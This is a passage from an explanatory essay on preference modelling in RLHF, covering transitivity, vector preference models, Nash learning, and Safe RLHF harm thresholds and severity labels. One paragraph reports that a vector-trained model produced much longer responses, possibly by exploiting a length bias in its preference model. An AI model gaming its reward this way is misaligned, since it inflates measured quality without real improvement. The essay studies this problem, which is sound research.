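| Moderate or weak stochastic transitivity | does not shrink as n grows | does not shrink |

(The table leaves out constant factors, and the result for a latent scale requires a smooth link such as the logistic or the normal.)

The second row is surprising because strong stochastic transitivity allows many patterns, such as the car buyer's choices, that no latent scale can closely approximate. But it also requires that if the insult ranks as more harmful than the hint, the insult is judged more harmful than any third item at least as often as the hint is. Each judgement is therefore also evidence about nearby pairs in the table of preference probabilities.

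The right order of the items is hard to find. Shah and colleagues' most accurate method looks for the table that best fits the judgements under every possible order, and 20 items already have more than two billion billion orders. They don't know whether there is a fast way to do this, but they suspect not. A practical alternative treats the table as a matrix, keeps its strongest patterns and discards the rest as noise. With a hundred times as many items, this method's error falls by a factor of about 10, while the most accurate method's error falls by a factor of nearly 100.

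In simulations, the practical matrix method did better than Thurstone's model when the data didn't fit a scale. In one simulation, every item beat every lower-ranked item 90% of the time, no matter how far apart the two were. Thurstone's model predicts more lopsided results for bigger gaps. As the number of items grew, its error stayed roughly the same, while the matrix method's error kept shrinking.

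Weaker forms of transitivity hardly help in estimating preference probabilities. To prove this, Shah and colleagues reveal the correct order of the items and set some of the probabilities to 50%. A fixed fraction of the pairs can then have any probability from 50% to 100% without violating moderate stochastic transitivity, and one judgement of each such pair gives little information about its probability. So we can know which item in each pair usually wins and still know almost nothing about how often it wins. For estimating probabilities, most of the value of assuming a latent scale comes from strong stochastic transitivity, which the scale implies but which can also hold without one.

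These results apply to a fixed set of items that annotators can compare repeatedly or in many combinations. A language model can produce new responses without limit, and typical datasets contain each response in only one pair. A developer therefore needs a network that can predict the result of a comparison from the text of the responses.

### A vector for each response

A general preference model predicts which of two responses people will prefer without assuming that each has a score. The most direct way to build one is to put the prompt and both responses into a single text and train a language model to predict the winner. Such a model can represent any pattern of preferences, including cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks. Comparing every pair of 100 responses means running the network on 4,950 pairs, whereas a reward model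 scores only the 100 responses. The prediction can also change when the responses swap places, and shuffling their order during training doesn't fully prevent this.

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by having the network read each response separately and produce a vector, which is a list of coordinates. In the simplest case there are two coordinates, x and y, and the model predicts

log-odds of A beating B = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

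The logistic curve turns these log-odds into a preference probability. Exchanging A and B reverses their sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities of the two results add up to 1. The network needs to run only once per response, and comparing two vectors then takes very little computation.

To see how this allows cycles, picture each vector as an arrow from the centre of a circle. The product equals the length of one arrow times the length of the other times the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. The sine is positive for angles up to 180 degrees, so each response beats those in the half-circle anticlockwise from it. For the three annotators' cycle of the insult, the hint and the rumour, we can place the arrows like this:

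| Response | Angle of its arrow | Response that it beats | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0° | hint | 120° |
| Hint | 120° | rumour | 120° |
| Rumour | 240° | insult | 120° |

The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so if all the arrows have length 1, each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Shortening the arrows to about 0.89 gives the two-thirds majorities that giving each response a single score cannot reproduce.

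The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every response has y = 1, so the formula reduces to x(A) − x(B) and x is an ordinary score. With four coordinates, a model can contain both a scale and a cycle. Suppose we add a refusal to the other three responses. The first two coordinates can hold a score, 3 for the refusal and 0 for the rest, and the last two can hold the three arrows, with the refusal at the centre of the circle. When we add the two products, the refusal beats each of the others 95% of the time, while the insult, the hint and the rumour still beat one another in a cycle.

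Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough coordinates, the vectors can reproduce any preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Twice as many coordinates as responses is always enough. In practice, Zhang and colleagues used between two and eight coordinates.

### How well do the vectors predict preferences?

Zhang and colleagues first compared their vector model with a Bradley–Terry reward model on four datasets built to contain cycles. In one, the preferences ran in a circle through honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The vector model predicted 100% of the test comparisons correctly in all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model got 50% right in one and 62% to 63% in the others. They describe the Bradley–Terry model as behaving like a random guess, which is a little harsh, because any ranking of three responses in a cycle must get at least one of the three pairs wrong.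 If the test covered all three pairs equally, a model with scores could get at most 67% right.

The experiment confirms that the vectors can learn cycles, but the researchers had built those cycles into the data. In a more realistic test, they trained the models on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each model picked the better response. The vector model's results are for the number of coordinates that gave the highest average.

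| Category | Small network, single score | Small network, 6 coordinates | Larger network, single score | Larger network, 8 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.3 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 93.6 |
| Difficult chat | 63.4 | 75.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Safety | 85.7 | 85.3 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| Reasoning | 83.0 | 88.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
| Average | 74.9 | 82.3 | 90.6 | 91.9 |

The gain is large for the network with 2 billion parameters and modest for the one with 8 billion. There is no clear gain in the safety category, the closest to harmfulness. The researchers also chose the number of coordinates using results from the same benchmark, which slightly inflates the vector model's results.

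Cycles probably can't explain the improvement. RewardBench generally has one better and one worse response to each prompt, and when a response appears in only one pair, some set of scores can always rank that pair correctly. The vectors may make it easier for a small network to learn which features matter for which prompts. That would be a good practical reason to use them, but not evidence that people's preferences lack a scale.

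### Training as a game between two language models

Besides predicting preferences, the developer wants a language model that gives better responses. With a reward model, the developer aims to raise the average score, but without scores they need another way to decide whether one language model is better than another.

One option is to maximise the win rate against a fixed opponent, such as the language model before this stage of training. But if preferences form a cycle, the response that training favours depends on the opponent. Against an opponent that always gives the insult, training will favour the rumour, which wins two-thirds of the time. A language model that always gives the rumour would then lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives the hint.

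Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid choosing a fixed opponent. They call the language model's probabilities of giving each response to a prompt its policy. To compare two policies, we draw a response from each and ask which of the two a randomly chosen person would prefer. The goal is the policy whose win rate against its toughest opponent is as high as possible:

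best policy = the π that maximises, over all π, the minimum over all π′ of P(π beats π′)

The formula describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and receive its win rate as their payoff. The payoffs add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players choose a policy that solves the formula, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing policy alone. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues had considered this kind of learning shortly before.

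An equilibrium exists even if preferences are not transitive. Suppose v is the highest win rate that we can guarantee against every opponent. The opponent chooses from the same policies, so it can also guarantee v, which holds us to 1 − v. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the highest win rate we can guarantee equals the lowest the opponent can hold us to, provided that players may mix their options at random. So v = 1 − v, and v is one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. The proof requires the two probabilities for each pair to add up to 1, but it doesn't require preferences for different pairs to be consistent with each other.

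For the insult, the hint and the rumour, the best policy is to give each a third of the time. Whichever response a rival gives, the policy is equally likely to give the same response, which ties, one that beats it two-thirds of the time, or one that beats it one-third of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the policy wins exactly half the time overall. Any other mixture gives some response too often, and a rival can exploit this.

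In practice, the game also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model before this training. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), each player's payoff is its win rate, minus a constant times its own Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, plus the same constant times the opponent's divergence. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the game has only one equilibrium with this penalty but can have several without it, for instance when two responses tie.

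To find an equilibrium, a developer can let the language model play against itself and improve in small steps. Suppose it currently gives the insult 60% of the time and the hint and the rumour 20% each. Against this policy, the rumour wins 57% of the time, the insult 50% and the hint 43%, so the next step makes the rumour more common. As the rumour spreads, the hint does better, and once the hint becomes common, the insult does better again. Simple versions of this procedure can keep cycling in this way. Zhang and colleagues use such a procedure with their vector model, so their proof of convergence applies to the average of all the policies from training, not the last one. The penalty also helps, because it pulls the policy back towards the reference model at every step.

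### What does the equilibrium choose?

The mixed policy for the bank example is rather odd, since it picks at random among three harmful responses. If the refusal is added and beats each of the other three more than half the time, the equilibrium is always to refuse, even though the other three still form a cycle. Liu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about Condorcet cycles, show that this holds generally. If no two responses are exactly tied, always giving one response is an equilibrium if and only if that response beats every other more than half the time, and the equilibrium is then unique.

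They also show what happens when no response beats all the others. The responses divide in exactly one way into an ordered series of groups, where each group is either a single response or a cycle, and each response usually beats everything in the groups below it. An equilibrium uses only responses from the top group, so a cycle among bad responses does no harm if better ones are available. It can also leave out part of the top group. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle and the only equilibrium uses three of them a third of the time each and never uses the fourth.

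Nash learning can improve on Bradley–Terry training, which ranks responses by their Borda counts when annotators compare every pair equally often. In the earlier example with five annotators, Bradley–Terry training put A first, although C beat both of the others by three votes to two. Nash learning would choose C, and adding or removing a response that C beats would not change this.

When a cycle does affect the answer, the equilibrium mixture can favor a response that doesn't have the best average record. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A has by far the best average, winning 65% of its comparisons. Yet at equilibrium the language model gives C two-thirds of the time, and A and B only a sixth each. If it gave A more often, an opponent could exploit it by always giving C. Guarding against this makes sense in a contest, but a chatbot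 talking to a user has no such opponent. A developer might reasonably prefer the response with the best average, or treat the cycle as a sign that the comparison needs clearer criteria.

Liu and colleagues regard mixing as a benefit, because it could preserve minority preferences that reward-based training would eliminate. They prove that, in their model of a fixed panel of annotators who rank responses independently, the chance that one response beats all the others goes to zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, the chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many responses would about halve it. For large panels, it falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of responses. With many responses, equilibria would therefore nearly always be mixed.

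Like Liu and colleagues' theorem about cycles, this result depends on drawing a finite panel from a population that fits the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that under Bradley–Terry preferences without ties, Nash learning and reward-based training choose the same single response if neither is constrained to stay near the reference model. The variety therefore comes from who happens to be drawn for the panel.

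Nash learning also does not give responses in proportion to how many people prefer them. If 51% of people prefer one of two possible responses and 49% prefer the other, the equilibrium always gives the majority's choice. A developer who wants a chatbot to reflect minority views would have to aim for that directly.

### What a score contributes

Counting wins, estimating probabilities under weak assumptions and playing a game all work without a latent scale, but a score has the advantage of pooling evidence across pairs.

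Suppose annotators judge A against B 100 times and B against C 100 times. A wins 75 of the first set, and B wins 75 of the second. Nobody has compared A with C. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Reaching the same precision directly would take about 100 judgements of A against C. Under strong stochastic transitivity alone, the best estimate is that A beats C at least 75% of the time. With no assumption connecting the pairs, the existing judgements provide no information about how often A would beat C.

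If the assumption is wrong, the precision is an illusion. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, the prediction is off by 30 points, and further judgements of the other two pairs won't correct it. A developer with plenty of comparisons of every pair has little reason to take this risk, but one with a few scattered comparisons may do better with a slightly wrong scale than with a flexible model that has too little data. (Shah and colleagues' result for weak transitivity is an extreme case of the second problem.)

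The difference grows with the number of responses. A latent scale with a known link needs 49 numbers to describe the preferences among 50 responses, because only differences between scores matter. An unrestricted table needs 1,225, one for each pair. Vectors with eight coordinates need at most 400. A neural network can also use features of the text, so it doesn't have to learn each pair separately. If it has learned that instructions for a robbery nearly always lose to a refusal, it can apply this to new refusals and new instructions. But a more flexible network can also learn accidental patterns that a single score would have averaged out.

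Reinforcement learning makes such errors more harmful, because it searches for responses that the preference model favours. If a model that scores each response gives an odd one too high a score, the error affects that response's comparisons with every other response to the same prompt, and an annotator can expose it by comparing the response with any of them. A pairwise model can be right about the odd response in most comparisons and wrong only against the responses that the language model currently gives, so annotators would have to test those particular pairs to find the error.

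Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some reason for caution. The researchers used preference models of two sizes and two training methods to improve an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and measured the results after each of three rounds. This gave 12 comparisons of training with vectors and training with Bradley–Terry scores. GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses against a set of reference responses. The language model trained with vectors had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points.

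But its responses were also longer in all 12 cases. The benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer responses. On that measure, training with vectors did worse in ten of the 12 cases. In the most extreme case, the average response was 3,249 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 1,969 after training with scores, and the length-controlled win rate was 39.0% instead of 40.4%. The vector model may have put too much weight on length, and training may have exploited this. The results don't prove that, because responses usually grew longer when training used scores too. They also don't show that the more flexible model led to a better chatbot.

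### Do the numbers come back?

All of these methods use numbers, so they might seem to rely on a latent scale after all. The counting method gives each response a share of wins, the vector model gives it coordinates, and the Nash methods use win rates to determine which responses to make more common. Zhang and colleagues' training method even computes a single number for each response in every round, its average log-odds of beating a sample of the language model's current responses.

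Win rates don't imply an underlying scale, because they can be calculated from any table of preference probabilities, whatever produced the comparisons. When the insult, the hint and the rumour each meet the other two equally often, all three have win rates of 50%. These figures are correct as win rates, but they can't predict the two-to-one splits between the responses, which scores on an underlying scale would have to do.

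A win rate also depends on the opponent. Against the language model that gives the insult 60% of the time and the other two responses 20% each, the insult's win rate is 50%. If the model instead gives the hint 60% of the time, the insult's win rate rises to 57%, and if it gives the rumour 60% of the time, the insult's win rate falls to 43%. The insult ranks second of the three responses against the first opponent, first against the second and last against the third. On a latent scale, its score and rank would be the same against every opponent.

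If every response is compared with the same set of alternatives, each has one win rate, and the win rates rank all the responses. Training can use them exactly like rewards. But they measure how often people prefer a response to those particular alternatives, so a developer who chose a different set could get a different ranking.

A vector's coordinates are even less like amounts of harm. If we rotate all three arrows in the bank example by the same angle, every coordinate changes but every prediction stays the same, so no single coordinate measures how harmful the insult is. Only the products of pairs of vectors are meaningful, and they describe how people choose between two responses.

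When the top group is a cycle, Nash learning needs more than the winner of each pair, because the mixture depends on the size of the majorities and on how we express them. In the example where A beats B 90% of the time and the other two majorities are 60%, the equilibrium gives C 67% of the time if the payoff is the win rate. Zhang and colleagues use the log-odds as the payoff, which puts more weight on lopsided results, and the equilibrium then gives C 73% of the time. A developer who replaces scores with pairwise preferences still has to decide how much a 90% majority should count compared with a 60% one.

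## Which uses need more than an order?

Picking the best of several responses needs only an order, but training, weighing harm against helpfulness, and deciding whether a response is acceptable all need more. We can find out what a use requires by changing the scores without changing the comparisons and seeing whether the outcome changes.

### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-n sampling, a developer has a language model write several responses to a prompt and shows the user only the one with the highest score. If three responses score 0, 1 and 2, the user sees the third, and would still see it if the scores were 0, 1 and 70.

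Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue on these grounds that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, and doesn't have to predict preference probabilities accurately. They assume that every response has a true score, so their argument is about what the developer has to learn and leaves open whether harmfulness has a scale. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), explains that the usual formula assumes each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a bias of her own, and the differences between these biases follow the logistic curve. Best-of-n sampling doesn't need the assumption about the curve, but it still needs an order.

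Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier as an alternative to Bradley–Terry training. They split each comparison into two training examples, labelling the winner "won" and the loser "lost". The classifier learns to predict from a single response whether it won, and its confidence serves as the score. In effect, it estimates how often a response beats a typical opponent, much like counting wins. This gives the right order if the opponents all come from the same source and the responses lie on a latent scale.

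The experiments used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models stood in for the annotators, with added errors that were more common when two responses had similar scores. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the existing reward model scored its choice. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry training, and their scores fell less as the share of wrong labels grew, but Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

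The simulated errors followed the logistic curve, so the Bradley–Terry model was correct for these data, yet it often performed worse in the comparison. That supports the claim that a developer who only wants to pick a good response doesn't need the model. But the simulation doesn't test what happens when people's judgements have no consistent order, because its annotators had a built-in score.

"Ranking correctly" also has to mean more than ranking most pairs correctly. Suppose a reward model ranks 499 of 500 responses in the right order but puts the worst one at the top. It gets 499 of the 124,750 pairs wrong, or 0.4%, but best-of-500 sampling shows the user the worst response.

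### Training with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the result then depends on the gaps between scores. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a given prompt gives each response with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × e^(score/β)

*From Approximation to Emergence* derives this formula by maximising the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model.

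Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and β is 1. If the better response scores 1 point more, the trained model gives it 73% of the time, since e/(e + 1) is 0.73. If it scores 3 points more, the figure is 95%, even though the order of the two responses is the same.

With only two responses, the developer could undo this change by tripling β, but with three, the relative sizes of the gaps matter too. The table shows how often the trained model gives each response if all three start out equally likely and β is 1.

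| Scores | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 7% | 44% | 49% |

No value of β turns one row into the other, so this kind of training needs an interval scale. It doesn't need a zero, because adding a constant to every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels out. As β shrinks towards zero, the trained model gives the top response almost all the time, and the order is enough again.

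Gaps on a Bradley–Terry scale are log-odds, so we can use them to describe the trained model even if they don't measure amounts of harm. If annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and the reference model gives both equally often, the trained model gives A three times as often as B when β is 1, and 59,049 times as often when β is 0.1. But a large gap may not mean a large difference in harm, which is a problem if a developer wants the worst responses to become the rarest.

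Direct preference optimization uses the same formula in reverse. It treats β times the logarithm of (new probability/reference probability) as the response's score, apart from a constant that cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Each response therefore still has a score, stored in the language model's own probabilities. When the data always favour one of two responses, the method keeps widening the gap between their scores. A variant called IPO aims for a gap of fixed size, which the developer chooses.

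Methods that start from bare comparisons also need a source for their gaps. *RRC* describes a reward that compares each new response with a few "anchor" responses from a reference model and counts how many it beats. Suppose there are four anchors, and the judge finds refusals least harmful, followed by insults, hints and plans. If the anchors are three plans and one insult, a hint beats three of them and a refusal beats all four, so the gap is 1. If the anchors are one plan and three insults, the hint beats only one and the refusal still beats all four, so the gap is 3. If we put these counts into the formula above, with β at 1 and both responses equally likely at first, the refusal's share is 73% with the first set of anchors and 95% with the second.

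### Could gambles supply the differences?

Someone who wants the gaps between scores to measure more than how consistently annotators choose could ask them about gambles. For example, would they rather the chatbot gave the would-be robber the insult for certain, or took a small chance of giving him the complete plan and otherwise refused? Suppose an annotator finds the two equally bad when the chance of the plan is 1%. If refusal scores 0 and the plan scores 100, with higher scores being worse, the insult scores 1. If the annotator finds the hint as bad as a 5% chance of the plan, the hint scores 5.

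John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain conditions, we can assign the outcomes scores that predict all of her choices. The scores form an interval scale. The most controversial condition is independence. It requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after we mix the same chance of some third outcome into both. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described choices that break this rule, which many people make.

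Even if an annotator's choices meet every condition, it isn't clear that they measure harm. Suppose she accepts at most a 0.5% chance of the plan in place of the insult, so the plan's score is 200 times the insult's. She may think the plan is 200 times as harmful, or she may think it is 100 times as harmful and dislike taking chances with people's lives. Her choices would be the same either way. And if she has no settled way of weighing the insult against the plan, she can still name a percentage when asked, just as people who can't compare two crimes will pick one.

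For training, though, a mixture of harm and attitude to risk may be roughly what the developer needs, because a language model's policy is a gamble over responses. Suppose one model gives the hint every time, while another refuses nine times out of ten and otherwise gives the plan. Using the first annotator's scores, their average scores are 5 and 10, so the second model is worse. A ranking of the four responses can't show which model is worse, and neither can the share of annotators who pick one response over another. The practical difficulty is that people would have to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance. The harm from each response is also uncertain, so annotators would have to combine the chance that the chatbot gives the hint with the chance that the robber uses it.

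### Trading helpfulness against harm

Weighing harm against another quality requires a common unit. Suppose a novelist asks how her characters might rob a bank, and a developer subtracts each answer's harm score from its helpfulness score:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness minus harm | Helpfulness minus three times harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

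The detailed answer wins in the first calculation, but the vague answer wins if we triple the harm scores. Tripling them doesn't change how the answers rank on harm or the ratio of any two gaps in harm. So an interval scale for each quality isn't enough to determine the choice. The developer also has to know how much helpfulness is worth a unit of harm.

The unit of Bradley–Terry scores depends on how consistently annotators choose. Suppose annotators judge one answer more harmful than another 73% of the time, which gives a gap of 1 point. If more careful annotators did so 95% of the time, the gap would be 3 points. If all the other gaps also tripled, the developer would switch from the detailed answer to the vague one, although no answer had become more harmful.

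One way around the problem is to ask annotators which answer is better overall, which leaves each of them to decide how much of one quality to trade for another. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that this reduced agreement between annotators. Crowdworkers agreed on 69% of comparisons for helpfulness and 67% for safety when they judged the two separately, but on 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

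Dai and colleagues then compared two ways of combining the separate scores. The simpler one subtracted a fixed multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score, and they tried seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. With multiples of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, training improved one quality but worsened the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4, as the judge, still preferred the results of their own method.

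Their method maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. During training, the weight on harm rises when the average is above the limit and can fall again when it is below. The developer no longer has to choose an exchange rate, but has to choose a limit instead. (A fixed weight could in principle often lead to the same result as a limit, so much of the advantage may be that the method finds a suitable weight by itself.)

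### Deciding whether a response is acceptable

A limit on harm needs a fixed point on the scale, and comparisons can't provide one. Suppose the refusal has a harm score of 0, the insult 2, the hint 3 and the plan 7. If we subtract 5 from every score, all the predicted comparisons stay the same. But a limit that excludes any response scoring above zero would exclude the insult, the hint and the plan under the original scores, and only the plan under the new ones.

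Comparing responses to different prompts doesn't settle where the line falls either. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons made their reward models better at picking responses, especially when the responses to any one prompt were much alike. The comparisons can also show how the scores for one prompt relate to those for another. This leaves one unknown constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt, but the line could still fall anywhere, depending on that constant.

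Dai and colleagues solve the problem by asking for another kind of judgement. Before comparing responses, crowdworkers label each one safe or unsafe. It counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. A network called the cost model then learns from the comparisons and the labels together. Its loss for a pair has a term for the comparison and a term for each label:

loss = −ln σ( c(worse) − c(better) ) − ln σ( ±c(worse) ) − ln σ( ±c(better) )

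Here c is the cost, which is higher for more harmful responses. The sign is plus for an unsafe response and minus for a safe one. The comparison term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The label terms are also Bradley–Terry losses if we treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is always zero. A response labelled unsafe counts as more harmful than the borderline one, and a response labelled safe counts as less harmful. Under the model, a response with a cost of 2.2 has a 90% chance of being labelled unsafe, and one with a cost of 0 has a 50% chance.

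The combination gives a testable prediction. If annotators label the hint unsafe 90% of the time and the insult 50% of the time, their costs should be 2.2 and 0, and annotators should pick the hint as more harmful in 90% of comparisons. If they pick it in only 70%, no costs fit both kinds of judgement. This could easily happen, since people seem to weigh qualities differently when they judge responses one at a time.

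Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, which would require only an order and a cutoff. Because this is hard to guarantee for every response, they limited the average cost instead, which makes the sizes of the costs matter. If four responses have a cost of −1 and a fifth has a cost of 4, the average is zero, although one response in five is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of problem "safety compensation". *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reviews later methods that replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

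The results were good by the researchers' own measures. They started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53% of their test prompts, according to crowdworkers. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.5%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts from their own attacks on the model, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. They tested the comparisons more directly by replacing the cost model with a classifier trained only to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. This was much less effective at reducing harm, which suggests that the comparisons added useful information about degrees of harm within the safe and unsafe groups.

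### Severity levels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach with a dataset of 265,000 prompts and responses. Humans and an AI system together labelled the harm in each unsafe response as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time and requires a national or international response. By these definitions, the insult is presumably minor and the plan at least moderate.

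The levels form an ordinal scale with a fixed bottom, the line between safe and unsafe responses.

Ji and colleagues trained a model to assign these labels, and it distinguished safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy. It was weaker on severity, recognising 85% of the moderate cases, 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. Minor and severe cases each made up about 14% of the unsafe responses in the dataset, so rarity alone doesn't explain why minor harm was the hardest to recognise. Minor harm is the level next to "safe", where we expect the most borderline cases.

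The researchers also used the dataset to train three versions of Alpaca. One condition used a single overall preference from annotators, and the other used separate judgements and the Safe RLHF method. The table shows how often judges preferred the trained model to the original.

| Model | Helpfulness, single preference | Helpfulness, Safe RLHF | Harmlessness, single preference | Harmlessness, Safe RLHF |
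|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Safe RLHF did better in every case, though only barely for the harmlessness of Alpaca 1. The two conditions differ in both the questions annotators answered and the training method, so we can't tell how much the zero point contributed.

Ji and colleagues also had people grade the safety of responses from several language models, with grades of 3 or lower counting as unsafe. A cost of zero from their model fell between grades 3 and 4. They conclude that the cost can measure the safety of a single response, even though the model was trained with a loss for ranking pairs. But a Safe RLHF cost model also learns from safe and unsafe labels. The result shows that zero still separates safe from unsafe on new responses, but it doesn't show that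 the model learned this threshold from comparisons.

### Does an anchor remove the vagueness?

Safe and unsafe labels give the scale a zero without making "harmful" any less vague. Crowdworkers have to answer yes or no even when they would rather say "sort of", and zero is the cost at which the cost model predicts an even split between their answers. A response just above zero need not differ in any important way from one just below, and the line between them becomes sharp only when a developer treats them differently. The model's predictions still reflect the doubt, since it predicts an "unsafe" label 52% of the time for a cost of 0.1 and 48% of the time for −0.1.

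The rule about 14 categories settles some borderline cases. Read strictly, it makes the hint about cash unsafe because the hint poses some risk, however small. But "risk" is also vague. A bank's opening hours might help a robber, yet few people would call it unsafe to state them. If the instructions required a serious risk, many labels would change and the zero would move, even though nobody had changed their mind about which of two responses was more harmful. The Safe RLHF method also has a setting that shifts the threshold directly, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes this threshold simply as "predefined".

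So the line is partly a stipulation, but it isn't arbitrary. Any sensible line puts the refusal on one side and the plan on the other, and the labels record agreement where it exists. For cases in between, someone has to choose where to draw the line, as legislators do when they set a speed limit. We usually accept a limit of 50 kilometres an hour even though 51 is hardly more dangerous, but we expect the legislators to be able to defend it. If a developer draws the line where crowdworkers split evenly, the instructions and the choice of crowdworkers determine where it falls.

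Severity levels add more lines, each with its own borderline cases. A developer could use them to treat doubtful responses differently, for example by sending minor cases to a human reviewer. These minor cases would resemble the gap of undecided cases in Klein's account of "harmful", although the developer would still need to draw a line at each end of the group.

### Combining comparisons with ratings

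Some recent methods use both comparisons and judgements of single responses. *PRInTS* (2025) trains a judge for models that search for information in many steps. It rewards the judge for estimating scores accurately and for identifying the better of two steps. A comparison gets more weight when the two scores are far apart, because the order of such pairs is more reliable.

*PaTaRM* (2025) trains a judge to score each response separately by learning from pairs, without requiring annotators to provide absolute labels. But the judge can't learn from pairs what score makes a response acceptable, so any such threshold presumably has to come from what the underlying language model already associates with a score.

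*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how many labels a model needs if it gives each response both a mean score and a spread, like the version of distributional preference learning that uses normal distributions. Comparisons fix neither the zero nor the unit of such a model's scale. The unit is open because multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number changes no preference probability. Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold and whether it exceeds a higher one.

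Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, its mean must be 1 and its spread 1. If it exceeds the lower threshold only 69% of the time and the higher one still 50% of the time, its mean is again 1, but its spread is 2. In general,

spread = (higher threshold − lower threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the values of Φ⁻¹ for the shares of judgements that exceed the lower and the higher threshold. With enough labels, these two shares determine the mean and the spread without any comparisons, so the comparisons only add precision.

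Fang and colleagues report that their method beat other reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. But these datasets lacked the labels the method needed, so they took scores from another reward model or from judges' ratings and placed the thresholds at two percentiles of those scores, such as the 20th and the 80th. Two thresholds are enough to fix a zero and a unit mathematically, but placing them this way makes "good" and "bad" depend on what else is in the dataset. The same insult would fall below the lower threshold among thousands of polite refusals and above the upper one among thousands of plans for robberies.
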